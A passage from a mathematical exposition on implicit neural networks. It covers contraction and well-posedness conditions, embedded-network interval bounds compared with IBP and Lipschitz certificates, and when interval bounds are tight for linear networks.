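Weighted dominance doesn't make the map $z \mapsto \Phi(Az + s)$ a contraction, as the alternating example shows. The remedy is to move only part of the way at each step:

$$T_\alpha(z) = (1 - \alpha)z + \alpha\,\Phi(Az + Bu + b), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

A point is fixed under $T_\alpha$ exactly when it solves the original equation, because $z$ cancels and leaves $\alpha z = \alpha\Phi(Az + Bu + b)$. If $T_\alpha$ is a contraction for at least one value of $\alpha$, the network has exactly one hidden state for the input $u$.

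Jafarpour and colleagues prove this whenever $\mu_\eta(A) < 1$. Let $d$ be the size of the most negative diagonal entry of $A$, or 0 if there is none, and let $\mu_+$ be the larger of $\mu_\eta(A)$ and 0. Then

$$T_\alpha \text{ contracts by the factor } 1 - \alpha(1 - \mu_+) \quad \text{for } 0 < \alpha \le \alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + d}.$$

For the proof, take two states with difference $e$ and apply $T_\alpha$ to both. The slope of each activation function lies between 0 and 1, so for each node there is a number $\theta_i$ in that range such that the new difference is

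$$e'_i = (1 - \alpha + \alpha\theta_i A_{ii})\,e_i + \alpha\theta_i \sum_{j \ne i} A_{ij}e_j.$$

The step limit keeps the factor in front of $e_i$ nonnegative, because $\theta_i A_{ii} \ge -d$ and so the factor is at least $1 - \alpha(1 + d) \ge 0$. We can therefore take absolute values without losing the sign of $A_{ii}$. Since $|e_j| \le \eta_j\|e\|_\eta$,

$$\frac{|e'_i|}{\eta_i} \le \Bigl[1 - \alpha + \alpha\theta_i\Bigl(A_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i}\frac{\eta_j}{\eta_i}|A_{ij}|\Bigr)\Bigr]\|e\|_\eta \le \bigl[1 - \alpha(1 - \mu_+)\bigr]\|e\|_\eta.$$

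The inner bracket is at most $\mu_\eta(A)$, and multiplying it by $\theta_i$ gives at most $\mu_+$. The factor is below 1, so Banach's theorem applies. A negative measure gives no better factor than a measure of zero, because $\theta_i = 0$ when a ReLU node is off, which removes the effect of its damping.

For $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2z + u)$ the most negative diagonal entry has size 2, so $\alpha^* = 1/3$. The measure is $-2$, so $\mu_+ = 0$ and the contraction factor is 2/3. The averaged map is

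$$T_{1/3}(z) = \tfrac23 z + \tfrac13\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-2z + u).$$

While the node is off, each step multiplies $z$ by 2/3. Once it is on, the terms in $z$ cancel and the next step gives exactly $u/3$. For $u = 1$, starting from $z = 2$, the iteration gives 1.33, 0.89, 0.59, 0.40 and then 1/3.

The step $\alpha^*$ is the best in the range the theorem covers, but a larger step can be better. In this example, $\alpha = 1/2$ multiplies differences by $1/2$ when the node is off and by $-1/2$ when it is on, so the contraction factor is $1/2$ instead of $2/3$.

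Jafarpour and colleagues also prove a version for arbitrary norms, but it permits only much smaller step sizes. For this equation, the best factor it guarantees is about 0.98, so gaining one decimal digit of accuracy could take nearly 100 iterations. With the result for the maximum norm, six iterations are enough.

Comparing the solutions for two inputs $u$ and $v$ in the same way gives

$$\|z_u - z_v\|_\eta \le \frac{\|B(u - v)\|_\eta}{1 - \mu_+}.$$

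The hidden state thus changes continuously with the input. The bound loosens as the measure approaches 1; at 0.95, it allows the state to move by up to 20 times the norm of $B(u - v)$.

### How the conditions compare

El Ghaoui and colleagues show that a network is well-posed if the spectral radius of $|A|$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Plain iteration then finds the solution. This is the row-sum condition with the best choice of units, because by the Collatz–Wielandt formula

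$$\rho(|A|) = \inf_{\eta > 0}\, \max_i \sum_j \frac{\eta_j}{\eta_i}|A_{ij}|.$$

We can apply the change of units to a ReLU network itself, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Replacing each $z_i$ by $z_i/\eta_i$ and adjusting the weight matrices and biases to match gives a network with the same outputs and row sums below 1.

Weighted dominance uses $A_{ii}$ where this formula uses $|A_{ii}|$, so it holds whenever the spectral radius is below 1 and also allows strong self-damping.

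Winston and Kolter work with the ordinary Euclidean norm. They require the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part $(A + A^\top)/2$ to be below 1, and this eigenvalue is the matrix measure for the Euclidean norm. Their condition neither implies weighted dominance nor follows from it, as two matrices show:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

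In $F$, the second node feeds the first, but not the reverse. Solving the linear system for the weights gives $\eta = (4, 1)$. The measure is then $3 \cdot \tfrac14 = 0.75$, so $F$ satisfies weighted dominance. But the symmetric part of $F$ has eigenvalues $\pm 1.5$, so the Euclidean condition fails.

In $R$, the second node excites the first and the first inhibits the second. The two entries cancel in the symmetric part, so it is zero and the Euclidean condition holds. Dominance would need $2\eta_2 < \eta_1$ and $2\eta_1 < \eta_2$, which together give $4\eta_1 < \eta_1$, and this is impossible.

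Plain iteration can fail for $R$ even though the solution is unique. With $s = (0, 5)$ the solution is $(2, 1)$, but iteration from $(0, 0)$ cycles through $(0, 5)$, $(10, 5)$ and $(10, 0)$ and back to $(0, 0)$. Winston and Kolter also take partial steps, though for ReLU they average before applying the activation function. In this example, their convergence guarantee covers every step size below 0.4.

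In *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) added weights to the Euclidean condition. Their condition requires that some diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive entries make $2\Lambda - \Lambda A - A^\top\Lambda$ positive definite. Setting $\Lambda = I$ gives Winston and Kolter's condition. For matrices whose first column is zero, such as $F$, the unweighted condition requires $A_{12}^2 < 4(1 - A_{22})$, while the weighted one requires only $A_{22} < 1$.

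| Condition | $A = (-2)$ | $F$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest row sum of absolute values below 1 | fails (2) | fails (3) | fails (2) |
| Spectral radius of absolute values below 1 | fails (2) | holds (0) | fails (2) |
| Weighted diagonal dominance | holds | holds | fails |
| Euclidean condition | holds (−2) | fails (1.5) | holds (0) |
| Euclidean condition with weights | holds | holds | holds |

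The last condition in fact covers every matrix that satisfies weighted dominance. Write $N = I - M$, with $M$ as before. If $N\eta > 0$ for some positive $\eta$, then there is also a positive $\xi$ with $N^\top\xi > 0$, since the inverse of $N$ has no negative entries. Set $\Lambda_{ii} = \xi_i/\eta_i$. The symmetric matrix $\Lambda N + N^\top\Lambda$ has no positive off-diagonal entries and sends $\eta$ to a positive vector, so it is diagonally dominant after rescaling and therefore positive definite. Replacing $N$ by $I - A$ changes only the signs of some off-diagonal entries, and for every $x$

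$$x^\top\Lambda(I - A)x \;\ge\; |x|^\top\Lambda N|x|,$$

which is positive unless $x = 0$.

For two ReLU nodes we can say exactly what dominance gives up. If both diagonal entries are below 1, suitable weights exist exactly when

$$|A_{12}A_{21}| < (1 - A_{11})(1 - A_{22}).$$

The exact criterion for uniqueness, positive principal minors, is the same inequality without the absolute value. Dominance therefore treats every loop between two nodes as self-reinforcing, even when one connection is inhibitory, as in $R$. Interval bounds also lose the cancellation between connections of opposite sign, so weighted dominance, unlike the Euclidean conditions, carries over to the equation for the bounds.

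The other conditions are still used when the goal isn't to compute interval bounds. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) applies the spectral-radius test to controllers, and *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies networks built on Winston and Kolter's condition.

### Feedforward networks always satisfy the condition

To write a feedforward network as an implicit one, El Ghaoui and colleagues stack its hidden layers with the last layer first, so that $z = (z_K, \dots, z_1)$ and

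$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & W_K & & \\ & 0 & \ddots & \\ & & \ddots & W_2 \\ & & & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \vdots \\ 0 \\ W_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All other blocks of $A$ are zero. The bottom row of the equation computes the first hidden layer from the input, the row above it computes the second layer from the first, and so on. Solving the rows from the bottom up is the same as running an ordinary forward pass of the network.

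Now give every node in the $i$-th block from the top the weight $\eta_i = \delta^i$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A row in block $i$ has nonzero entries only in block $i + 1$, and the ratio of the weights is $\delta^{i+1}/\delta^i = \delta$. The diagonal of $A$ is zero, so

$$\mu_\eta(A) = \delta \cdot \max_{k = 2, \dots, K} \|W_k\|_\infty,$$

where $\|W_k\|_\infty$ is the largest row sum of $|W_k|$. Any $\delta$ smaller than 1 divided by the largest of these norms brings the measure below 1. Such a $\delta$ exists however large the weights are and however many layers the network has. The first layer's weights are in $B$ and don't enter the condition at all.

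Davydov and colleagues state the same result with the same weights. Their theorem is correct, but their proof wrongly takes $\delta$ large. With the last layer listed first, their definition of the measure gives the ratio $\delta$, not $1/\delta$, so $\delta$ must be small.

The small network with two hidden nodes and two logits has only one hidden layer, so its matrix $A$ would be zero. To get a less trivial example, include the logits in the state, with the identity as their activation function. Then

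$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & W_2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The unweighted row sum for each logit is $1 + 1 = 2$, so the unweighted condition fails. With weight 1 for the logits and 0.4 for the hidden nodes, each logit's row sum becomes $0.4 \cdot 2 = 0.8$. The rows of the hidden nodes are zero, so the measure is 0.8. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so these weights correspond to $\delta = 0.4$.

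No node is connected to itself, so $\alpha^* = 1$ and plain iteration converges. If iteration starts at zero, the first step gives the hidden values, the second gives the logits, and further steps change nothing. In any feedforward network, plain iteration reaches the exact solution in as many steps as the state has layers.

Weights that prove uniqueness may still say little about how far the output can move. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks*, bound the sensitivity of the output by

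$$\frac{\eta_{\max}}{\eta_{\min}} \cdot \frac{\|B\|_\infty\|C\|_\infty}{1 - \mu_+}.$$

Suppose a network has ten hidden layers and $W_2, \dots, W_{10}$ all have norm 2. With weights of the form $\delta^i$, the best choice is $\delta = 0.45$, which gives a bound of about $13{,}000\,\|B\|_\infty\|C\|_\infty$. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives $512\,\|B\|_\infty\|C\|_\infty$.

Only loops can make dominance fail when every self-connection is below 1. Suppose that a loop passes through several different nodes. Dominance requires $|A_{ij}|\eta_j < (1 - A_{ii})\eta_i$ for each connection from node $j$ to node $i$ along it. When we multiply these inequalities around the loop, every weight $\eta$ appears once on each side and cancels:

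$$\prod_{\text{connections in the loop}} |A_{ij}| \;<\; \prod_{\text{nodes in the loop}} (1 - A_{ii}).$$

A feedforward network has no loops, so its fixed point is unique whatever weights training produces. If a loop in a network with feedback violates this inequality, no choice of $\eta$ gives weighted dominance, and training has to limit $A$ itself. For the loop in $R$, the product on the left is 4 and the product on the right is 1. Adding a self-connection of $-2$ to each node would raise the right-hand side to 9, and $R$ would then satisfy weighted dominance, with steps of at most 1/3.

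## Output bounds as the fixed point of an embedded network

In a feedforward network, interval bound propagation computes each layer's box from the previous layer's. In an implicit network, the bounds on a node depend on the bounds on every node that feeds it, possibly including the node itself, so finding the bounds requires solving an equation. Jafarpour and colleagues wrote this equation as a second implicit network, the embedded network. They proved that weighted diagonal dominance of $A$, which guarantees a unique hidden state for the original network, also guarantees a unique solution for the embedded network.

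### Building the embedded network

Split the weight matrix into $A = P + Q$. The matrix $Q$ contains the negative off-diagonal entries of $A$. The matrix $P$ contains the positive off-diagonal entries and the whole diagonal, including any negative entries on it. For an input box with bounds $\underline u$ and $\overline u$, the embedded network is

$$\begin{aligned}
\underline z &= \Phi(P\underline z + Q\overline z + B^+\underline u + B^-\overline u + b),\\
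\overline z &= \Phi(P\overline z + Q\underline z + B^+\overline u + B^-\underline u + b).
\end{aligned}$$

The affine rule then gives the output bounds $\underline y = C^+\underline z + C^-\overline z + c$ and $\overline y = C^+\overline z + C^-\underline z + c$.

Each node of the original network has a lower copy and an upper copy in the embedded network. A positive weight between two different nodes connects lower copies to lower copies and upper copies to upper copies. A negative weight between them connects each copy of one node to the opposite copy of the other, because a node is lowest when the nodes that inhibit it are highest. IBP treats these weights in the same way, but the embedded network differs in keeping self-connections within one copy even when they are negative.

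To see why this is right, hold everything else that feeds node $i$ fixed and call the total $s$. The node's value solves $z_i = \varphi_i(A_{ii}z_i + s)$, where $\varphi_i$ is its activation function. Under weighted dominance $A_{ii}$ is below 1, so there is exactly one solution. If $s$ grows by $\Delta s$, the solution changes by some $\Delta z$ with

$$(1 - \theta A_{ii})\,\Delta z = \theta\,\Delta s, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 1.$$

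The factor on the left is positive, so the solution never decreases as $s$ increases. The node therefore takes its smallest value when $s$ is smallest, and it feeds that same value back to itself. Using the upper bound for the feedback would combine two values the node can't have at once.

### The enclosure theorem

Suppose that $\mu_\eta(A) < 1$ for some positive weights $\eta$. The theorem of Jafarpour and colleagues states that for every input box:

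- the embedded network has exactly one fixed point $(\underline z^*, \overline z^*)$, and $\underline z^* \le \overline z^*$;
- every input $u$ in the box has a hidden state $z_u$ with $\underline z^* \le z_u \le \overline z^*$.

The first part of the proof compares matrix measures. The embedded network is itself an implicit network, with the weight matrix

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} P & Q \\ Q & P \end{pmatrix}.$$

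Both copies of node $i$ get the weight $\eta_i$. The diagonal entry in either copy's row is $A_{ii}$, because $Q$ has a zero diagonal. For every other node $j$, the entry $A_{ij}$ appears in exactly one of the two blocks, so it contributes $(\eta_j/\eta_i)|A_{ij}|$ to the row once. Each row of $E$ therefore has the same sum as the corresponding row of $A$, and the two matrices have the same measure. The uniqueness theorem for implicit networks then applies to $E$. Because the diagonal entries are also the same, the theorem gives the same step limit $\alpha^* = 1/(1+d)$ and contraction factor.

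The second part shows by induction that the box encloses the true state. Run the averaged iteration for the original network at an input $u$ and for the embedded network side by side, starting all of them from zero. Suppose that $\underline z \le z \le \overline z$ holds after some number of steps. Subtracting the update of the lower bound from the update of the state gives

$$\begin{aligned}
z'_i - \underline z'_i ={}& (1 - \alpha + \alpha\theta_i A_{ii})(z_i - \underline z_i) \\
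&+ \alpha\theta_i\Bigl[\sum_{j\ne i}P_{ij}(z_j - \underline z_j) + \sum_{j \ne i}Q_{ij}(z_j - \overline z_j)\Bigr] \\
&+ \alpha\theta_i\Bigl[\sum_j B^+_{ij}(u_j - \underline u_j) + \sum_j B^-_{ij}(u_j - \overline u_j)\Bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

Every term on the right is nonnegative. The step limit makes the first factor nonnegative. In the sums with $P$ and $B^+$, both factors are nonnegative, and in the sums with $Q$ and $B^-$, both are nonpositive. The state therefore stays above the lower bound and, by the same argument, below the upper bound. Both iterations converge, so the inequalities also hold in the limit.

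Steps that are too long can reverse the order of the bounds and the state. For $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2z + 1)$, start with a lower bound of 0, a state of 0.5 and an upper bound of 1. A full step turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the lower bound is above the state. A step of $\alpha^* = 1/3$ gives 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, which are still in order.

If the input box contains only one point $u$, setting both copies equal to $z_u$ solves the embedded equations. This solution is unique, so the bounds equal the true state. Applying the induction to two nested input boxes shows that the smaller box never gives wider bounds, so bisection can find the largest radius that the embedded network certifies.

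The construction comes from control theory, where a system is called mixed monotone if its dynamics can be separated into an increasing and a decreasing part. The averaged iteration is Euler's method, with step $\alpha$, for the differential equation $\dot z = -z + \Phi(Az + Bu + b)$. According to Jafarpour and colleagues, computing the bounds takes as much computation as two forward passes of the original implicit network.

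### The IBP box as a special case

Davydov and colleagues show that for a feedforward network the fixed point of the embedded network is the IBP box. Stack the hidden layers with the last one first, as before. The diagonal of $A$ is then zero, so $P = A^+$ and $Q = A^-$. The bottom rows of the two embedded equations contain only the input, and the rows above them contain only the layer computed just before. With $\underline z_0 = \underline u$ and $\overline z_0 = \overline u$, the bounds for layer $k$ are

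$$\underline z_k = \Phi(W_k^+\underline z_{k-1} + W_k^-\overline z_{k-1} + b_k), \qquad \overline z_k = \Phi(W_k^+\overline z_{k-1} + W_k^-\underline z_{k-1} + b_k).$$

Solving from the bottom up repeats the IBP calculation layer by layer. The output rule is also the same, so the two methods return identical boxes.

For example, in the small network with weights $W_1 = W_2$, if the state includes the logits, two full steps of the embedded iteration from zero give the same hidden and logit boxes as IBP.

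The enclosure theorem provides a way to extend IBP's bounds to networks with feedback, but for feedforward networks it gives no bounds that IBP doesn't already give.

### Treating the diagonal like every other weight

Another way to extend IBP is to apply its rule to all of $A$, including the diagonal:

$$\begin{aligned}
\underline z &= \Phi(A^+\underline z + A^-\overline z + B^+\underline u + B^-\overline u + b),\\
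\overline z &= \Phi(A^+\overline z + A^-\underline z + B^+\overline u + B^-\underline u + b).
\end{aligned}$$

Repeating these two assignments is plain interval iteration. In *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, Wei and Kolter (2022) introduced bounding an equilibrium model by solving an interval equation modelled on IBP. They proved that this equation has a unique solution if the layer's weights have a special form. Jafarpour and colleagues attribute the equation above to Wei and Kolter.

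Plain interval iteration differs from the embedded network only when a self-connection is negative. Take a single node with identity activation and the equation $z = -0.5z + u$. The true state is $u/1.5$, so its range is two thirds as wide as the input interval. The embedded network gives exactly this range, because its lower bound solves $\underline z = -0.5\underline z + \underline u$. In plain interval iteration, each bound depends on the other. The width $w$ then satisfies $w = 0.5w + (\overline u - \underline u)$, so it is twice the width of the input interval and three times the true width. For inputs between 1 and 2, the embedded box is $[0.67, 1.33]$ and the plain box is $[0, 2]$.

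With stronger damping, plain iteration diverges. For $z = -2z + u$, each step doubles the width of the box and adds the width of the input interval. Smaller steps only slow the growth. The plain equation has exactly one solution, but for inputs between 1 and 2 its lower bound is 1 and its upper bound is 0. The embedded network gives the exact interval, $[1/3, 2/3]$.

A ReLU prevents the bounds from diverging, but they can still be useless. For $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2z + u)$ and the single input $u = 1$, the plain equation has three solutions. In one, both bounds equal the true state, 1/3. Another is the box $[0, 1]$, even though the input has no uncertainty, and the third has these two bounds reversed. Weighted dominance holds here, so it doesn't guarantee that the plain equation has a unique solution, as Jafarpour and colleagues also point out.

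Davydov and colleagues prove that plain iteration converges to a single box if the spectral radius of $|A|$ is below 1. They also show that this box always contains the embedded one. Their proof of the second claim assumes that the step limit $\alpha^*$ equals 1, which is true only when no self-connection is negative, and in that case the two methods coincide anyway. The claim is nevertheless correct. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the negative self-connections, with zeros elsewhere. At the embedded fixed point,

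$$A^+\underline z^* + A^-\overline z^* = P\underline z^* + Q\overline z^* + D(\overline z^* - \underline z^*) \;\le\; P\underline z^* + Q\overline z^*,$$

so one plain step can only lower the lower bound, and by the same calculation it can only raise the upper one. A plain step applied to a larger box also gives a larger box. Plain iteration that starts from the embedded box therefore produces boxes that each contain the one before, and they converge to the plain fixed point.

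For ReLU networks, we can describe the relation between the two methods more exactly. The equation $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_{ii}z_i + s)$ has the solution $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)/(1 - A_{ii})$, so we can solve each self-connection by hand. This gives an equivalent network without self-connections and with the weights $A_{ij}/(1 - A_{ii})$ between different nodes. Plain iteration on the new network has the same fixed point as the embedded network of the old one. The spectral radius condition for the new network requires positive weights $\eta$ with

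$$\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{|A_{ij}|}{1 - A_{ii}}\,\eta_j < \eta_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

which is weighted dominance of $A$. The embedded network's whole advantage over plain iteration on a ReLU network thus comes from solving the self-connections exactly before calculating with intervals.

### A network with two nodes

Jafarpour and colleagues compare the methods on a ReLU network with two nodes, no biases, and $C = I$, so that the output equals the hidden state. Its weights are

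$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac14 & -\tfrac14 \\ \tfrac34 & -\tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 1 \\ 1 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first input ranges over $[0, \tfrac13]$ and the second over $[1, 2]$. With equal weights $\eta$, the measure of $A$ is $\tfrac12$, so the enclosure theorem applies. At the step limit of 0.8, each step of the averaged iteration multiplies the error by at most 0.6.

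To find the embedded box by hand, we solve the self-connections first, which divides all other weights by $1 + \tfrac14$. Both nodes stay on, and the four bounds satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
\underline z_1 &= 0.8 - 0.2\,\overline z_2, & \overline z_1 &= \tfrac{26}{15} - 0.2\,\underline z_2,\\
\underline z_2 &= 0.4 + 0.6\,\underline z_1, & \overline z_2 &= \tfrac{16}{15} + 0.6\,\overline z_1.
\end{aligned}$$

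The solution is the box $[0.394, 1.606] \times [0.636, 2.030]$, as in the paper.

In the plain equations, both lower bounds are negative before the ReLU, which sets them to 0. The upper bounds are then $\tfrac{13}{6}$ for the first node and $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{13}{6} + \tfrac43 = \tfrac{71}{24}$ for the second. The spectral radius of $|A|$ is about 0.68, so this solution is unique.

Jafarpour and colleagues report a much smaller plain box, $[0.034, 1.727] \times [0, 2.103]$. Those numbers solve an equation that counts each negative self-connection twice, once with the same bound and once with the opposite bound, instead of the plain equation stated in the paper. Bounds from that equation aren't sound. For $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2z + 1)$, both bounds are 1/5, but the true state is 1/3. In the two-node example, the error makes plain iteration look better than it is, so correcting it strengthens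 the paper's case for the embedded network.

The optimal box is also easy to find here. Since both nodes are on for every allowed input, the output is a linear function,

$$y_1 = \frac{3u_1 + 9u_2}{14}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{13u_1 + 11u_2}{14},$$

and both coordinates are smallest at $(0, 1)$ and largest at $(\tfrac13, 2)$.

| Method | First output | Second output | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal box | [0.643, 1.357] | [0.786, 1.881] | 0.71 and 1.10 |
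| Embedded network | [0.394, 1.606] | [0.636, 2.030] | 1.21 and 1.39 |
| Plain interval iteration | [0, 2.167] | [0, 2.958] | 2.17 and 2.96 |
| Lipschitz bound | [−0.482, 2.518] | [−0.089, 2.911] | 3 and 3 |

The embedded box is still 70% too wide in the first coordinate. Its lower bound there is calculated with the second node, which inhibits the first, at its upper bound of 2.030. But the first node is lowest at the input $(0, 1)$, where the second node is only 0.786. Putting that value into the equation for $\underline z_1$ gives 0.643, the true minimum. The embedded network thus accounts for how a node depends on itself, but not for how two nodes depend on the same inputs.

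### Comparison with Lipschitz bounds

The last row of the table uses a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that changing each input coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each output by at most $L\varepsilon$. Under weighted dominance, the earlier sensitivity bound on the output, $L_\eta = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{\eta_{\min}} \cdot \frac{\|B\|_\infty\|C\|_\infty}{1 - \mu_+}$, is one such number. It certifies an answer when the margin at the original input exceeds $2L_\eta\varepsilon$ for every rival class, since the correct logit can fall by $L_\eta\varepsilon$ while the rival's rises by the same amount. $L_\eta$ is a single number for the whole network, so checking an image takes one forward pass.

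In the two-node example, $L_\eta = 3$ for equal weights. The original input is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac32)$, and no coordinate can move by more than $\tfrac12$, so each output can change by at most $3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$. Choosing the best weights $\eta$ lowers $L_\eta$ only to 2.88.

Even an exact Lipschitz constant loses information that a box can keep. Davydov and colleagues prove that the widest side of the optimal output box is at most the widest side of the input box times the exact Lipschitz constant over the input box. This holds because the output coordinate with the widest range reaches its minimum and maximum at two points of the input box. These points are no further apart than the widest side of the input box, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change between them.

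The inequality can be strict. In the example, the exact constant is $\tfrac{24}{14} \approx 1.71$ and the widest side of the input box is 1, so the Lipschitz bound on each output's range is 1.71. The true ranges are 0.71 and 1.10. The bound is loose because it applies the most sensitive output's rate to both outputs and treats the first input's interval as if it were as long as the second's, when it is only a third as long.

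This theorem is about the optimal box, which is usually out of reach. For the embedded box, a similar result follows from the sensitivity bound for implicit networks. Compare the embedded fixed point for the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $u$ with the fixed point for $u$ alone, where both copies equal $z_u$. Widening the input from a point to a ball changes what enters each copy of node $i$ by $\varepsilon\sum_j|B_{ij}|$. Since $E$ has the same measure as $A$, the sensitivity bound gives

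$$\|\underline z^* - z_u\|_\eta,\ \|\overline z^* - z_u\|_\eta \;\le\; \frac{\|B\|_\infty\,\varepsilon}{\eta_{\min}(1 - \mu_+)}.$$

Passing this through $C$ shows that the output bounds differ from $y(u)$ by at most $L_\eta\varepsilon$. The embedded box lies inside the Lipschitz box for every valid choice of $\eta$, so the embedded network certifies every answer that this Lipschitz formula certifies. Plain iteration has no such guarantee. In the two-node example, its upper bound for the second output is 2.958, above the Lipschitz bound of 2.911.

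### The 2021 test on handwritten digits

Jafarpour and colleagues also tested the methods on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Their implicit network had 100 hidden nodes. They trained it for accuracy, not for tight bounds, but required $\mu_\eta(A) \le 0$, which is stricter than dominance. For each perturbation radius, they checked all 10,000 test images and averaged the running time over ten trials.

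| Method | Time for 10,000 images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 2.25 s | lowest above zero |
| Plain interval iteration | 218 s | zero at every radius tested |
| Embedded network, separate logit boxes | 9.1 s | higher than Lipschitz |
| Embedded network, merged margins | 11.3 s | highest |

If the Lipschitz and embedded methods all used the same weights $\eta$, their ranking was guaranteed, because each method certifies every answer that the looser ones do. In the experiment, the differences were large enough to matter on a trained network. Merging the last layer with the subtraction of logits added about two seconds for all 10,000 images, or 0.2 milliseconds per image.

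The training condition probably contributed to the failure of plain iteration. A measure of at most zero requires every node to damp itself at least as strongly as all other nodes together can influence it, after weighting. These negative self-connections make the embedded iteration stable, but they add to the uncertainty in plain iteration. If they push the spectral radius of $|A|$ above 1, the plain equation can return a wide box even for a single input, as it does for $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2z + 1)$. That would explain why plain iteration certified nothing even at the smallest radius, and perhaps also why it took so long. The result is weak evidence of how plain iteration would perform on a network trained for it.

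Jafarpour and colleagues also attacked the same network with PGD and with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Accuracy under attack stayed far above the accuracy certified using the embedded network, especially at larger radii. No complete verifier checked the images that were neither certified nor successfully attacked, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this gap comes from loose bounds.

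*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) describes interval certificates for equilibrium models as usually loose and attributes this to errors that accumulate in deep networks. But the looseness depends on the weights, which training can change. In *CerDEQ*, Li, Wang and Lin (2022) trained an equilibrium model with propagated bounds and reached a certified accuracy of 35% at radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

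## When interval bounds are tight

IBP can be exact on one network and almost useless on another of the same size, depending largely on the signs of the weights. This is easiest to see in a network without activation functions, where the optimal box and the IBP box both have short formulas.

### What a box leaves out

Take a linear network with two layers, $y = W_2W_1u$, and let every input coordinate change by up to $\varepsilon$. (Biases shift both boxes equally and don't affect their widths.) The whole network is one linear map with matrix $W_2W_1$, so applying the affine rule once to this matrix gives the optimal box. IBP applies the rule to each layer in turn. Both boxes are centred at the output for $u$, but their radii differ:

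$$r^{\text{opt}} = |W_2W_1|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1, \qquad r^{\text{IBP}} = |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1.$$

To compute the optimal radius, we multiply the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. The tightness of output $i$ is the ratio $\tau_i = r^{\text{opt}}_i / r^{\text{IBP}}_i$.

The small network with two inputs and two logits is linear near $u = (1, 0.5)$, because both hidden nodes stay on. There,

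$$W_2W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |W_2|\,|W_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each logit has an optimal radius of $2\varepsilon$ and an IBP radius of $4\varepsilon$, so the tightness is ½. The first logit is the sum of the hidden values $u_1 + u_2$ and $u_1 - u_2$, in which $u_2$ cancels. IBP bounds the two hidden values separately, so it misses the cancellation.

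The loss can be worse in a sum with more shared terms. Krukowski and colleagues give the example of adding $1 + x + 2y$ to $1 - x - 2y + z$, where all three variables lie between $-1$ and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum by $[-5, 9]$. The sum simplifies to $2 + z$, which lies in $[1, 3]$, so the bounds are seven times too wide. Affine arithmetic avoids this by keeping the linear expressions and bounding them only at the end, which makes it exact for linear networks of any depth. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, affine arithmetic replaces the ReLU with a linear function and adds a new variable for the error, so the amount of computation depends on how many ReLUs have such inputs.

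This loss is called the wrapping effect in numerical work on differential equations. Each step rotates or shears the set of possible values, and the method then encloses the result in a new axis-aligned box larger than the set.

For a linear network with two classes, the tightness $\tau$ of the margin is the fraction of the safe radius that IBP can certify. If the margin at $u$ is $m$ and can fall by at most $g\varepsilon$ within radius $\varepsilon$, the predicted class cannot change while $\varepsilon < m/g$. The IBP bound falls by $g\varepsilon/\tau$, so it stays positive only while $\varepsilon < \tau m/g$. In the small network, the merged test covered the full safe range because the merged margin has a tightness of 1, even though each logit has a tightness of ½.

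High tightness doesn't make a network robust. The one-layer network $y = 100u$ has a tightness of 1 but magnifies every change a hundredfold. Shrinking the weights of a linear network doesn't make it tighter either, because multiplying a layer by a positive constant changes both radii by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

### The sign condition

Input $j$ influences output $i$ along one path through each hidden node $k$. The strength of that path is the product $(W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}$, and the entry of $W_2W_1$ for this pair is the sum over all paths. By the triangle inequality,

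$$\Bigl|\sum_k (W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_k \bigl|(W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\bigr|,$$

with equality exactly when no two path products have opposite signs. The left side enters the optimal radius and the right side enters the IBP radius. IBP is therefore exact for every input box if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all nonzero path products share a sign. Mao and colleagues proved this condition and call a network that satisfies it propagation invariant. They have since formalized their theoretical results in Lean. The condition has the same form for deeper linear networks, where a path passes through one node in each hidden layer.

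A network with no negative weights satisfies the condition trivially, but negative weights don't rule it out. For example,

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & -4 \\ -5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

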